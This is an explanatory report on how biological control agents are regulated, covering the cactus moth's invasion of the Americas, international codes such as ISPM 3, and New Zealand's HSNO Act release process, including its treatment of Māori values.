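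The moth eats most flat-padded prickly pears, including many North American species that it never encountered in its native range. This broad diet did not matter in Australia, which has no native cacti, and Zimmermann and colleagues call the release there "rational and safe". In Delfosse's terms, the hazard was large but no native plant was exposed to it. The moth's good record in Australia was therefore no evidence that it would be safe in the Americas, where prickly pears evolved.

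### The Caribbean releases

Nevis received its first cactus moths in 1957, to control prickly pears that were replacing grass on overgrazed land. Antigua, Montserrat and other islands also used the moth. These cacti were native, unlike the Australian weeds. Zimmermann and colleagues report that nobody contested the decision at the time. They are sure that no regulator would allow it today, because the moth could attack other native cacti and because specialists now think it unwise to use biological control against any native plant.

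A catalogue of weed agents also lists introductions of the moth to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Both are US territories, so the United States had used the moth as a weed control agent before it had to fight it as a pest.

Cuba, by contrast, decided not to import the moth, although prickly pear was an important weed there in the early 1970s. Refusing the import was the one power Cuba clearly had, but people found the moth there in 1974 anyway, and nobody knows how it arrived. It controlled the weed well. When Zimmermann and colleagues wrote, nobody had studied its effects on Cuba's native cacti.

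### How the moth reached Florida

Early accounts of the Florida invasion assumed that the moth had flown from island to island and then crossed the 144 km from Cuba. Zimmermann and colleagues found this hard to believe. In Cuba the moth was abundant only around Guantánamo, about 800 km from the Florida Keys, and the longest recorded flight by an egg-laying female was 24 km.

The nursery trade was an easier route. During the 1980s, more than 300,000 prickly pear plants entered Miami from the Dominican Republic each year. Inspectors at Miami's ports intercepted cactus moth larvae 13 times between 1981 and 1986. These interceptions prove that live larvae were travelling with the plants, but not that Florida's first moths arrived that way.

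Both routes may have operated at about the same time. This could help explain why the moth initially advanced through Florida at an estimated 256 km a year, whereas in Australia it had spread unaided by only 16 to 24 km in two and a half years. Another possible reason is that cacti were sparser in Florida, so females had to travel further to find them.

Later sources have not settled the matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries control insects with radiation, wrote in *Sterile Insect Technique Curtails Pest Threat to Mexico's Opuntia Cactus Sector* that the source was probably an infested shipment of ornamental plants. Mexico's plant and animal health agency, SENASICA (2021), leaves open whether the spread was natural or accidental. Andraca-Gómez, Lombaert and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Local dispersal pathways during the invasion of the cactus moth* that researchers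 were "still far from understanding" what had shaped the invasion.

Responsibility for the invasion depends on the route. If the moths flew, the island releases led to the invasion without any further mistake. If they came in nursery plants, the traders and the American inspection system share the blame. Even then, the Dominican plants would probably have carried no larvae if nobody had brought the moth to the Caribbean.

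In Florida the moth attacks all six native prickly pears, including the critically endangered semaphore cactus. It had reached Georgia by 1999 and later invaded Louisiana and Texas.

### Mexico's losses and its eradications

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that 79 species of prickly pear were at risk in North America. Of these, 51 grow only in Mexico and 19 in both Mexico and the United States. In Australia and South Africa the moth had killed whole populations of small and medium-sized species. Tree-like species survive an attack, but they decline if the moth destroys their young plants. But the researchers warned against predicting a disaster from the Australian experience. Local predators, diseases and climate would affect the moth in Mexico, and it had failed to establish in Kenya.

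Prickly pear is also a crop in Mexico, where people have grown it for food since at least 6500 BC. According to the IAEA, 30,000 producers grow about 300,000 tonnes a year for people to eat, and another 28,000 people process and pack it. Growers use 150,000 hectares for fodder, 60,000 for fruit and 10,500 for the pads, which Mexicans eat as a vegetable. The cactus grows wild on about 3 million more hectares.

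Mexico began looking for the moth in 2002. Zimmermann, Bloem and colleagues (2021), in *Successful Area-Wide Programme that Eradicated Outbreaks of the Invasive Cactus Moth*, date the first find to 10 August 2006 on Isla Mujeres, a small island off the Yucatán Peninsula. A second outbreak appeared on nearby Isla Contoy on 4 May 2007.

Field teams set baited traps, cut back infested cacti and replaced host plants with other ornamentals. When these measures had reduced the population, the programme released moths that American staff had reared in Florida and sterilised with gamma radiation. A wild female that mates with a sterile male produces no offspring, so the population shrinks if enough of the males are sterile. Mexico declared the moth eradicated in October 2009, after three of its life cycles passed without a detection.

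Accounts differ on the details. Mexico's environment ministry, SEMARNAT, says officials announced the eradication in September 2008. It also reports that the moth was found at Cancún, so the moth may have spread beyond the two islands before the teams eliminated it.

The IAEA gives no total cost for the campaign, but Mexico clearly paid a good part of it. Mexico ran the surveillance and provided field teams, and it helped fund the American programme in Florida to keep the moth from moving along the Gulf Coast towards Texas. The IAEA lists Mexican, American and international bodies as partners, but no Caribbean government.

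Eradication was possible because the outbreaks were small and Mexico found them early. The moth was much harder to stop on the American mainland. The United States stopped releasing sterile moths in 2012, and the moth has been in Texas since 2017. By 2022 it had spread across more than 27,000 square kilometres there, although its advance has since slowed. SEMARNAT warns that the moth could enter Mexico across the northern border or on storms from the Caribbean.

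### What the releasing state owed its neighbours

In 1957 Nevis, Antigua and Montserrat were British colonies, so any duty under international law would have fallen on Britain. The obvious treaty to consult is the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), which dates from 1951 and now has more than 180 parties. Its current text gives each country "sovereign authority" to restrict the agents that enter its territory. This authority does not oblige a country that releases an agent to ask anyone else.

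A more general rule did exist. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a British Columbia smelter that damaged land in Washington State. It reasoned that no state may use its territory in a way that causes serious injury in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. This rule could in principle apply to an insect, but Mexico or the United States would have struggled to prove a case against Britain, because nobody could establish the moth's route and people on other islands had also moved it.

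The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity repeats the general rule and calls on parties to promote notification and consultation about activities likely to harm biodiversity in other countries. But it came 35 years after the first Caribbean release, and the United States has never ratified it. In 1957, a releasing state had at most a vague duty to avoid serious harm abroad and no specific duty to notify its neighbours.

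This gave governments little incentive to consider harm abroad. Suppose a release is worth 5 to the island that makes it, with an expected loss of 1 on the island and 50 in other countries. A government that counts only its own people's interests sees a net gain of 4 and goes ahead, even though the total expected loss is 51. A rancher who releases weevils without considering safflower growers makes the same mistake, but a national regulator can stop the rancher.

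### The 1995 code of conduct

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency that hosts the IPPC's secretariat, developed a code of conduct over about six years. FAO members endorsed it in November 1995, and it appeared in February 1996 as the IPPC's *Code of Conduct for the Import and Release of Exotic Biological Control Agents*, the third International Standard for Phytosanitary Measures (ISPM 3). The drafters were responding to a general concern about side effects, at first mainly on economically important species such as crops, honey bees and silk moths, and later on all native plants and animals.

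Under the code, each government should name an authority, and nobody should import an agent without that authority's consent. The importer first prepares a dossier. The dossier should identify the pest and explain its importance, then identify the agent and describe its origin, biology and natural enemies. It should also analyse the agent's host range and any danger to human and animal health.

If an importer wants to release the agent, the dossier should also analyse the risks to other species and the wider environment, and report laboratory tests or field observations of what the agent eats. The authority should approve the tests. The importer should describe emergency procedures in case the agent shows "unexpected adverse properties" after release.

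The authority evaluates the dossier, can ask for more tests, and sets conditions that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The code does not define that level. The exporter must comply with the import permit, label the package and make it strong enough to prevent escapes. If possible, the exporter should send the insects in a dormant stage and without their host plants. The exporter should also tell the receiver the route in advance so that the package does not sit unattended at an airport.

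Most agents for classical biological control should go straight to quarantine on arrival. The code advises keeping wild-collected insects there for at least one generation, which gives staff time to confirm the species. A country without secure quarantine can use a station in another country.

After approving a release, the authority should keep reference specimens and record how many agents the programme released, where and when. It should encourage monitoring of the target and other species, and make sure somebody takes corrective action if problems appear. The importer should report problems, help to solve them and share safety information.

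### What the 2005 revision changed

Governments adopted a revised standard in April 2005, and it remains in force. It is available in a later printing, IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2016), and the current edition (IPPC, 2025) covers the same organisms.

| | 1995 code | 2005 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exotic agents that can reproduce; could extend to genetically engineered organisms | Adds sterile insects, pollinators and other beneficial organisms; excludes living modified organisms and microbes for controlling vertebrates |
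| Risk analysis | The importer writes it and the authority evaluates it | The authority carries it out, using the importer's information |
| Evidence on host range | A report of tests or field observations | "Available information", especially a list of confirmed hosts |
| Emergency plans | The importer should describe them | The importer is "encouraged" to describe existing plans; the authority must have its own |
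| Neighbours | The authority should consult them to "clarify and resolve" conflicts | Authorities are "encouraged to communicate" details |
| Monitoring | The authority should encourage it | The authority may do it |
| Importer's duties after release | Report problems, help to solve them and share safety information | None listed separately |

The standard's scope widened for ordinary beneficial insects but narrowed for the most contentious agents. It excludes living modified organisms, including insects with gene drives (genetic elements that can spread through a wild population and across borders). It also excludes microbes used against vertebrate pests, including Australia's rabbit virus and the proposed carp virus.

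The revision also moved risk analysis from the importer to the authority. This removes a conflict of interest, because an importer who wants a release has a reason to understate its risks. However, the authority needs enough scientists to do the analysis.

Under the 1995 code, the importer carries the burden of proof, because an importer who fails to satisfy the authority gets no consent. The 2005 revision is less clear about who carries it. It treats the agent as a potential pest, which favours caution, but it also requires a technical justification for regulating a pest and for the strength of the restrictions, so an authority that refuses an agent needs a reason it can defend. The revision includes an instruction to take uncertainty into account but no method for doing so, and neither text gives extra weight to the permanence of a release.

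McEvoy and Coombs, whom Zimmermann and colleagues quote, proposed a much stricter rule that would treat each new agent as "guilty until proven innocent". An agent would be presumed unnecessary, unsafe and ineffective until somebody showed otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. This rule would probably have stopped the Caribbean releases. Zimmermann and colleagues feared that such reactions would discourage countries that had never tried biological control, including some with no other way to deal with their weeds.

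### Informed, but without a veto

The 2005 revision gives neighbouring countries less influence than the 1995 code did. Under the code, the authority should consult them and try to resolve any conflict of interest. Under the revision, it can send them details of the planned release and take no action on their reply. Neighbours may also be told later. The code listed consultation among the authority's duties before import, when a programme could still look for another agent fairly cheaply. The revision refers only to the period before release, by which time scientists may have spent years testing the insect in quarantine.

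Under both versions, the releasing country makes the decision, but a neighbouring government that receives a notice can object, send evidence or ask for a delay.

It is also doubtful that either version would have helped Mexico in 1957. The code applied to neighbours in the same "ecoarea", a region with similar plants, animals and climate. Nevis's closest neighbours included Antigua and Montserrat, which wanted the moth themselves, while Mexico is roughly 2,500 km away. The 2005 text also suggests informing regional plant protection organisations, one of which might have passed the news on. But somebody would still have had to realise that an insect released on a small island could threaten a Mexican crop.

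A veto for every exposed country would have had the same problem, because Mexico could not have vetoed a release it had never heard of. It would also let a country that stood to lose 1 block a release worth 50 to its neighbour. Australia accepted a similar risk when it required its ministers' council to be unanimous, but the council has only a few members, who deal with each other regularly. An insect that can cross the Caribbean may eventually expose dozens of countries. Compensation could in theory protect a country with a small loss without blocking a valuable release, but neither version of the standard provides for it.

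Neither version binds governments in the way a treaty does. Almost every duty is something an authority "should" do, and the revision states that it is not intended to alter obligations under the IPPC. A government can make parts of the standard binding by writing them into its own law. Regional bodies, including Europe's, have based guidance on the standard.

Trade law gives the standard some further force, because World Trade Organization rules presume that import restrictions are lawful if they conform to IPPC standards. This helps a country keep an agent out of its own shipments and ports, but doesn't help it stop a neighboring country from releasing one.

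### Whether countries follow the standard

Kairo, Cock and Quinlan examined how countries had used the 1995 code before the revision. They looked at 104 introductions of 43 species of natural enemy in 42 countries and territories since 1996. Importers or officials had prepared a dossier or an environmental assessment for at least 75 of them. Five had no dossier, and the researchers could not find out what had happened for most of the rest.

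This is a good rate for a voluntary code, but it is unclear how much of it the code caused, because the study has no comparable figure for the years before 1996 and some countries already had their own procedures. The rate also doesn't reflect the quality of the dossiers, since one that omits an important plant counts the same as a thorough one.

The researchers also sent a questionnaire to 25 developing countries without a long history of running their own programmes, and 17 replied. Fourteen knew of the code and 13 followed it at least partly. Forty-six per cent of respondents said the code had made introductions more rigorous and 27 per cent said it had made them slower. Twenty per cent said it had made them easier, which makes sense in a country where officials previously had no procedure to follow.

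The officials were reporting on their own conduct, and the researchers worked for CABI, which carries out biological control, but some answers were unflattering. Most respondents said that other agencies and interested groups in their country knew little about the code. Seven of the 17 countries named a lack of technical capacity as the main obstacle, and eight had no quarantine facilities. A country that lacks technical capacity may have nobody who can review a dossier. The 2005 revision asks the authority to carry out the risk analysis itself, which put more work on the institutions that were already weakest.

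The code had the least effect on what happened after agents were released. Kairo and colleagues found that dossiers contained little about remedial action and that many releases had no adequate follow-up because money was short. They credit the code with helping regional collaboration, but they give no figure for how often authorities consulted their neighbours and don't say whether a consultation ever changed a decision.

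### A wasp to control the moth

The United States is now considering releasing a South American wasp, *Apanteles opuntiarum*, to control the introduced cactus moth. The wasp's young develop inside the moth's larvae. APHIS's *Stakeholder Consultation for Proposed Environmental Release of Novel Biological Control Agents* lists the petition for release, on which the public had until 10 October 2026 to comment.

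The main question about the wasp is whether it would also attack North America's native cactus-feeding moths. Zimmermann and colleagues had worried about this in 2000 when they considered a related wasp, which attacks many kinds of moth. Researchers chose *A. opuntiarum* because they regard it as specific to the cactus moth.

Mexico has good reason to welcome a wasp that attacks the moth before the moth arrives. Australia and South Africa would want to keep the wasp out, because the moth still helps control their prickly pears. Zimmermann and colleagues foresaw that such countries might have to find ways to exclude the moth's enemies. Both are an ocean away, so the wasp is unlikely to reach them on its own, but it could travel inside larvae in a shipment of cacti, as the moth may have done to reach Florida. Neither country neighbours the United States, so under ISPM 3 nobody would need to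 tell them about the release.

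## New Zealand: statutory tests and public hearings

New Zealand's law comes closer to defining an acceptable level of risk than ISPM 3, which does not define one. The regulator must refuse an agent that is likely to do certain kinds of serious harm, however useful it would be. It may approve any other agent only if the benefits outweigh the harm. Anyone can object, and one objector can force a public hearing. After a full release, the regulator has almost no power over the agent.

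### What the Act replaced

Senior officials in the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry used to decide which agents New Zealand would introduce, according to *New Zealand's biological control process reviewed* (2010), an article from the forestry research institute Scion. The *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* (the HSNO Act) gave these decisions to an independent body, the Environmental Risk Management Authority, which the Environmental Protection Authority (EPA) replaced in 2011.

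Under section 25 of the Act, nobody may import, field test or release a new organism without an approval. A species is new if it was not present in New Zealand immediately before 29 July 1998, when this part of the Act took effect. Every genetically modified organism also counts as new, as does any species that New Zealand has eradicated. So does any species brought in illegally before the 1998 date, except rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus.

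A fixed date means nobody has to show that an insect is dangerous before the Act applies to it. It also prevents a programme from choosing a different law. An Australian programme can avoid the Biological Control Act if it has its other permits, and most do. In New Zealand, every new agent needs HSNO approval unless it is needed in an emergency nobody could have foreseen.

### How an application proceeds

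The applicant first prepares a dossier, which must identify the agent and describe its proposed use, its relationship to species already in New Zealand and all its possible adverse effects on the environment. The dossier must also cover any organism that cannot be separated from the agent, such as a microbe living inside an insect, and report what certain overseas governments have decided about the agent. The applicant consults independent experts and Māori before applying.

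Before the formal application, EPA staff compare this material with the Act's minimum standards and assess the likely risks and benefits. An applicant who learns at this stage that an agent would probably fail can drop it without receiving a refusal.

The EPA must notify the public within 10 working days of receiving the formal application. Anyone may make a written submission within the next 30 working days, giving reasons and saying whether they want to speak at a hearing. The EPA also consults government departments and must pay particular regard to the Department of Conservation. It can commission reports from outside experts, and must make them available to the applicant and submitters at least 10 working days before the hearing.

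The EPA must hold a public hearing if the applicant or any submitter asks for one. Both sides can call evidence. The committee in charge has many of the powers of a commission of inquiry and can choose whether to allow cross-examination. In Australia, by contrast, an objector has no right to an inquiry.

The committee must include at least one member of the EPA, and its members must together have expertise in the subject of the application. The hearing must start within 30 working days of the deadline for submissions, and the committee must announce its decision within 30 working days after the hearing. These limits and those for the earlier stages add up to 100 working days, the figure in Landcare Research's *Applying to Release Weed Biocontrol Agents*. The EPA can extend a limit if the people involved consent or if the extension would not unduly harm them.

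The committee must give written reasons and send them to everyone who made a submission. The applicant or a submitter can appeal to the High Court, but only on a question of law. An objector could appeal if the committee had failed to apply one of the minimum standards, but not merely because it had believed the applicant's entomologist instead of theirs.

The environment minister cannot tell the EPA how to decide an application but can take over one that would have significant effects. The EPA then holds a public inquiry and makes a recommendation, which the minister must consider but need not follow.

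### Harms that no benefit can outweigh

Section 36 sets the minimum standards. The EPA must decline an application if the organism is likely to:

- significantly displace any native species within its natural habitat;
- significantly damage natural habitats;
- significantly harm human health and safety;
- significantly harm New Zealand's inherent genetic diversity; or
- cause disease, act as a parasite or carry disease, unless that is the purpose of the release.

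Without the exception in the last standard, the Act would rule out parasitic wasps and disease-causing fungi, which are among the most common kinds of agent.

Suppose a weed costs farmers $20 million a year, and a beetle would eliminate that loss but do $2 million of damage a year to garden shrubs. The EPA could approve the beetle, because the minimum standards don't cover garden shrubs and the benefit is larger than the harm. If the beetle were likely to displace a native plant from its habitat, the EPA would have to refuse it, even if farmers gained $200 million. An Australian minister could approve that same beetle after deciding that its harm to the native plant was significantly less than the harm from the weed.

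The minimum standards give the strongest protection to native species, including obscure insects that nobody has an economic reason to defend, but no special protection to crops, honey bees or the income of people who use the weed. Under these standards, the beekeepers who defended Paterson's curse would have had to argue that their losses outweighed the benefits to other farmers.

No benefit can outweigh a failure to meet the standards, but they apply only to harm that is both likely and significant. If the committee thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the beetle would displace the native plant, it would probably not call that outcome likely. It would then weigh the risk, along with other harms, against the benefits. A minister who takes over an application to release an organism from quarantine can also specify what counts as significant in that case.

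### Weighing benefits against harm

An agent that meets the minimum standards must also pass the test in section 38, which allows the EPA to approve it only if its positive effects outweigh its adverse effects. The EPA may also decline an application if it lacks the information to assess the adverse effects. The applicant therefore carries the burden of proof on the overall balance, although the minimum standards require a refusal only when serious harm is likely.

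Section 7 requires everyone who makes decisions under the Act to consider "the need for caution in managing adverse effects" when the science on an organism's harmful effects is uncertain. This is much weaker than the proposal by McEvoy and Coombs to treat every agent as guilty until proven innocent, because a committee that has considered caution can still approve an agent whose effects are uncertain.

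The committee must also consider whether the agent could form an undesirable self-sustaining population and how easy it would be to eradicate. These criteria help distinguish a greenhouse predator that would die in winter from a weevil that would spread across the country. They are less useful for comparing classical agents, because all of them are meant to establish and none would be easy to eradicate. As in Australia, the law does not specify how much extra weight to give permanent harm.

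Landcare Research explains that, in practice, the EPA ranks the likelihood and size of each benefit and risk on a scale. This lets it consider effects that are hard to price, such as the loss of a native insect, but it does not produce a single figure like the 10.5 to 1 ratio in the Paterson's curse inquiry. Readers can see how the committee ranked each effect and still disagree about whether a large but unlikely harm outweighs a moderate and likely benefit.

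### Rapid assessment and conditional release

The Act has a quicker route, called rapid assessment, for low-risk organisms. The EPA can approve an organism this way if it is "highly improbable" that the organism could, among other things, establish a population in New Zealand, reduce a valued species or damage natural habitats. A classical agent can hardly meet this test because it is meant to establish a population. The route better suits a predator for greenhouse use that could not survive outdoors.

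Parasitic wasps may have difficulty qualifying for rapid assessment, even if they could not survive outdoors. The organism must be highly unlikely to be a parasite, and there is no exception for organisms released to parasitise pests. On a literal reading, an application to release a greenhouse wasp that parasitises whitefly would have to be publicly notified.

The New Zealand Parliament added conditional release in 2003. The EPA can set conditions that limit where people use an organism, require monitoring and contingency plans, or restrict who may handle it. An application for conditional release also has to meet the minimum standards and pass the balancing test, but the EPA takes the effect of the conditions into account.

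| | Rapid assessment | Full release | Conditional release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Establishment and harm are highly improbable | Meets minimum standards; benefits outweigh harm | Same tests, after allowing for the conditions |
| Public submissions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual decision-maker | EPA general manager | Committee | Committee |
| Conditions on the organism | None in the basic version; a second version allows them | None allowed | Yes |
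| Duration | Permanent in the basic version | Permanent | Five years by default |

When a conditional approval expires, the organism must be disposed of unless the EPA has granted another approval. This is practical for animals in a greenhouse, but rarely for an insect that has established in the wild. A short trial of a slow-spreading agent might work, since CSIRO destroyed its leaf-mining moths in 1980 soon after releasing them. But a trial that ends before the agent has spread will reveal little about how a large population would behave, and a longer one may become impossible to reverse.

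### After a full release

When the EPA approves a full release, section 38 requires it to do so without controls, so it cannot order the applicant to monitor the agent or stay away from a particular forest. The organisms that are hardest to recall therefore get the approval with the fewest conditions. Whoever releases the agent normally has to notify the EPA within a month. If nobody releases it within five years, the approval lapses unless the EPA extends it.

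A fully released species also stops being a new organism, so other people can spread it without asking the EPA. The Act allows the EPA to reassess organisms in containment or on conditional release, but not those with a full release. If a fully released agent turned out to be harmful, officials would have to control it under other laws, such as the Biosecurity Act 1993, and it might already have spread widely. Australia's Authority can at least revoke a declaration to prevent further releases.

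A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that conditions on a flying insect are hard to enforce, and the EPA might rely on them too much if it could use them to approve a doubtful agent. Under the rule, the committee must decide whether the agent would be acceptable with no control. This argument does not explain why the EPA cannot require monitoring, which is possible however far the agent spreads.

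The rules on liability also differ from Australia's. A person who releases a new organism in breach of the Act, or ignores the conditions of an approval, must pay for any damage this causes, even if they took reasonable care. There are a few defences, such as an unforeseeable natural disaster. A court can also impose a penalty of up to $500,000 on an individual and $10 million or more on a company.

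A farmer cannot use this special claim against someone who followed an approval, but the provision leaves all other legal claims in place. An approved programme therefore lacks the protection from nuisance claims that an Australian declaration gives.

### Two generalist predators

Generalist predators are difficult to assess because they eat many kinds of prey. Testers cannot rely on relatedness to choose test species, as they do for weed agents, because a predator's prey may have little in common except size. *Risk assessment procedures for biological control agents in New Zealand* (Gerard and Barratt, 2021) compares the predatory bug *Macrolophus pygmaeus*, for which the application was declined, with the predatory mite *Neomolgus capillatus*, which researchers considered for an application.

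The Act does not prohibit generalist predators, so an applicant does not have to show that a predator eats only the pest. To meet the first minimum standard, the predator must not be likely to displace a native species within that species' natural habitat. For example, a predator that eats 50 kinds of insect could meet the standard if it stays in sown pasture and eats mainly introduced pests, even if it sometimes eats native insects on farms. A predator with an equally broad diet that moves into native forest would fail if it was likely to displace even one native species there.

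Often, nobody knows whether a predator would move into the forest. The minimum standards may not then require the EPA to decline the application, because no one has shown that harm is likely. The EPA can still decline it for lack of information, or because it decides that the benefits do not outweigh an uncertain risk. An applicant proposing to release a generalist predator therefore needs good evidence about where it lives as well as what it eats.

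The bug is evidence that applicants can fail after going through the process. The mite is weaker evidence of how the tests distinguish between cases, because Gerard and Barratt describe it as a candidate for an application, not an approved agent.

### What two objections did in the tutsan case

Tutsan is a yellow-flowered shrub brought to New Zealand as a garden plant in the 1800s. It was out of control by 1924 and has threatened hill-country farms since the 1950s. Livestock will not eat it, and even small infestations are hard work to clear. The farmer-led Tutsan Action Group applied to release a moth whose larvae eat the plant's leaves, stems and seeds, and a beetle whose larvae can strip its leaves.

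The EPA's 2016 announcement, published on Scoop as *Moth and beetle join forces in the fight against tutsan*, records 13 submissions. All supported the moth, but two opposed the beetle. The EPA approved both insects.

An objection in New Zealand therefore cannot block a release by itself. The two objectors could require a hearing, present evidence and appeal on a point of law, which no one could have done when officials made decisions internally. But the committee had to decide whether the beetle met the minimum standards and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The number of people on each side was irrelevant to both tests, so two well-supported objections could have outweighed eleven expressions of support.

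The announcement does not give the objectors' reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the objections influenced the committee's reasoning. The objectors could not have won a compromise such as release in only one region, because a full release carries no conditions. But the committee could have approved just the moth or just the beetle, since they were separate organisms.

### Costs and the approval record

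In 2010 the Environmental Risk Management Authority reviewed how the Act had affected biological control, using questionnaires and discussions with researchers and industry groups. According to Scion's summary, scientists widely accepted the Act and valued a clear procedure that was free from political influence and considered a broad range of risks. Industry groups complained that the cost made biological control unaffordable for small groups of growers.

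Scion gives the example of eucalypt growers, a small industry facing many pests from Australia. Biological control is often the only suitable remedy. The review also suggested that regulating biological control agents under the same process as genetically modified organisms had led people to treat both with similar caution.

In a 2020 paper summarised by Landcare Research, Ehlers, Caradus and Fowler estimated the following costs for each weed agent, in New Zealand dollars.

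| | Cost |
|---|---|
| EPA application fee | 23,000 |
| All regulatory costs, including the fee | 55,550 |
| Total cost if other countries have already done much of the research | 138,300 |
| Total cost if New Zealand does the pioneering research | 364,550 |

Regulatory costs are about 15 per cent of the total for a new agent and about 40 per cent for one that other countries have already studied. Fowler had expected these costs to make some weed programmes fail, and was pleased to be wrong. The EPA charges less than its full costs because it recognises that weed control benefits the public.

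These figures are consistent with the eucalypt growers' complaint. Government agencies generally pay for weed agents, while a small industry may have to pay for its own. At the same prices, five new agents would cost such an industry about $1.8 million, and would still cost more than $1.5 million without any regulatory costs.

The division between regulatory and research costs is also somewhat artificial. A programme does some of its safety research because the EPA will ask for the results, so a stricter regulator would increase research costs too. But a careful programme would do much of this research anyway.

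Landcare Research counted 13 agents that the EPA had assessed and approved in five years, including nine insects and two disease-causing organisms for use against weeds. It does not report how many the EPA refused, so the approval rate cannot be calculated from this count. Even a high rate would not show that the EPA is lenient, because the EPA reviews proposals before anyone formally applies and may discourage bad applications at that stage.

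### The law in late 2026

Two bills could change this system. According to the New Zealand Government's disclosure statement, the Gene Technology Bill would move genetically modified organisms out of the HSNO Act and give them their own regulator. Ordinary biological control agents would stay under the HSNO Act, so the bill could end the joint regulation that the 2010 review blamed for excessive caution about agents.

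A parliamentary committee recommended changes to the Gene Technology Bill on 10 October 2025, according to the business ministry (MBIE) page *Gene technology regulation*. The NZ Herald reports that about 15,000 people had made submissions and that most opposed the bill. It then stalled because New Zealand First, a party in the governing coalition, objected to releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment. The Spinoff's *Divided over DNA* explains that the bill could not pass without that party's votes. In August 2026, with an election due in November, the bill was still waiting for its second reading (New Zealand Parliament, *Gene Technology Bill*, 2026).

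On 11 May 2026, the government introduced a separate bill to amend the HSNO Act. The bill follows a 2024 review that made 16 recommendations, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill*. In *Amendment Proposed To Streamline Hazardous Substance And New Organism Approvals* (Grigg, 2026), environment minister Nicola Grigg argued that the changes would give farmers easier access to pest-control products already available overseas. According to a Ministry for the Environment briefing, officials also had to adjust the amendments to keep genetically modified organisms under the HSNO Act, because the Gene Technology Bill had not passed.

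A parliamentary committee began examining the amendment bill in May and was due to report by 16 September 2026. A bill that Parliament has not finished before an election lapses unless the new Parliament revives it. The release tests described above apply until an amendment takes effect.

The changes most relevant to biological control concern rapid assessment and overseas evidence. The Ministry for Regulation's *RIS Omnibus changes to the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996*, an analysis of the proposals, favours making better use of rapid assessment routes and overseas regulators' assessments. Greenpeace objects that several amendments would weaken the precautionary approach. GE Free NZ, which campaigns against genetic modification, says the bill would fast-track modified organisms already released in the United States, Canada or Australia.

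Ehlers and colleagues estimate that overseas research cuts the total cost of an agent by more than $220,000. An overseas regulator's approval is less useful than the research behind it, because that regulator was considering different native species. The cactus moth, for example, was safe in Australia but dangerous in the Caribbean. New Zealand can reuse Australian results on how an insect feeds and breeds, but it still needs to find out whether the insect would attack species that live only in New Zealand.

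## New Zealand: Māori values and the Treaty of Waitangi in release decisions

The HSNO Act also requires the EPA to consider what a release would mean for Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people, but it gives them no veto. Some Māori objections concern harm that a host-specificity test can detect, such as a wasp attacking a native insect. The EPA must consider these as well as objections about harm to a spiritual or ancestral relationship, which no laboratory can measure.

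### The Treaty and the meaning of harm

In 1840 the British Crown and more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The English and Māori texts differ on how much authority the chiefs gave up, so modern laws usually refer to the Treaty's "principles" instead of its wording. The EPA uses four of these principles: partnership, protection, participation and potential.

Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Auckland Council pest plant biological control*, reviewed Māori responses to New Zealand release applications and found several recurring ideas. One is taonga, or treasured things, which in these cases usually means native species, land and water. But the target weed can also be valuable, as a medicine, a soil stabiliser or food for native animals.

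Kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, is the duty to protect taonga for future generations. It includes protecting mauri, the life force that sustains living things and the places they inhabit. A foreign insect might disturb the mauri of a forest, or help restore it by suppressing a weed smothering the trees.

Whakapapa, or genealogical relation, connects Māori to native plants and animals through shared ancestors, so harm to one species affects all the others. A newly imported beetle has no place in these relationships. It could gain one, since one account of the whakapapa of kūmara (sweet potato) includes the caterpillars that eat it, but too many foreign species have arrived too quickly for that to happen.

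Kirkpatrick stresses that there is no single Māori view. When Landcare Research asked Māori about agents to control Darwin's barberry, a South American shrub, one person was "happy that the trial takes place" and another wrote "Keep New Zealand clean of such elements".

### What the Act requires

The HSNO Act uses two verbs, one stronger than the other, and the Ministry for the Environment's *Reclassifying two organisms as not new* makes the same distinction.

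| Section | Decision-makers must | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "recognise and provide for" | The life-supporting capacity of air, water, soil and ecosystems; people's capacity to provide for their economic, social and cultural well-being, and for future generations |
| 6(d) | "take into account" | The relationship of Māori and their culture with ancestral lands, water, sacred places, valued plants and animals, and other taonga |
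| 8 | "take into account" | The principles of the Treaty |

The stronger duty, in section 5, covers the cultural well-being of all communities, while the two provisions specifically about Māori impose the weaker duty. Suppose an iwi (tribe) objects that a beetle would damage the mauri of its forest. The committee would make a legal error if it ignored the objection, and the iwi could appeal to the High Court. But if the committee considered the objection and decided that the benefits were larger, it could approve the beetle, because the iwi has no veto.

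Other New Zealand laws go further. The Conservation Act 1987 requires officials to "give effect to" the Treaty's principles, wording that was at issue in a Supreme Court of New Zealand (2018) case. According to vLex's summary of *Trans-Tasman Resources Ltd v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board*, the court in that case called for a "broad and generous construction" of the Treaty clause in a marine law that the EPA also applies. A court might therefore expect more than a token paragraph about Māori concerns in an HSNO decision, but the duty to consider an objection would still not require the EPA to follow it.

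### Who speaks to the committee

Ngā Kaihautū Tikanga Taiao, a Māori committee, advises the EPA on its policies, processes and decisions. The EPA's board appoints the four to eight members of Ngā Kaihautū, who can report on an application and bring in experts on Māori custom and knowledge. They act as guardians of the process and do not claim to represent all Māori. The committee that hears an application still makes the decision.

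The EPA also runs Te Herenga, a network of Māori environmental practitioners that has usually had 80 to 170 members. Applicants use it to circulate proposals before they apply. If an application could strongly affect Māori interests, the EPA recommends a reference group of three to five specialists, which the applicant usually pays for.

Few people reply to these approaches. Across 37 applications lodged between 1999 and 2022, Kirkpatrick found an average response rate of 8 per cent before the formal application. The number of replies has also fallen. Most applications before 2014 drew between 4 and 16 replies, but none from 2015 to 2020 drew more than 3.

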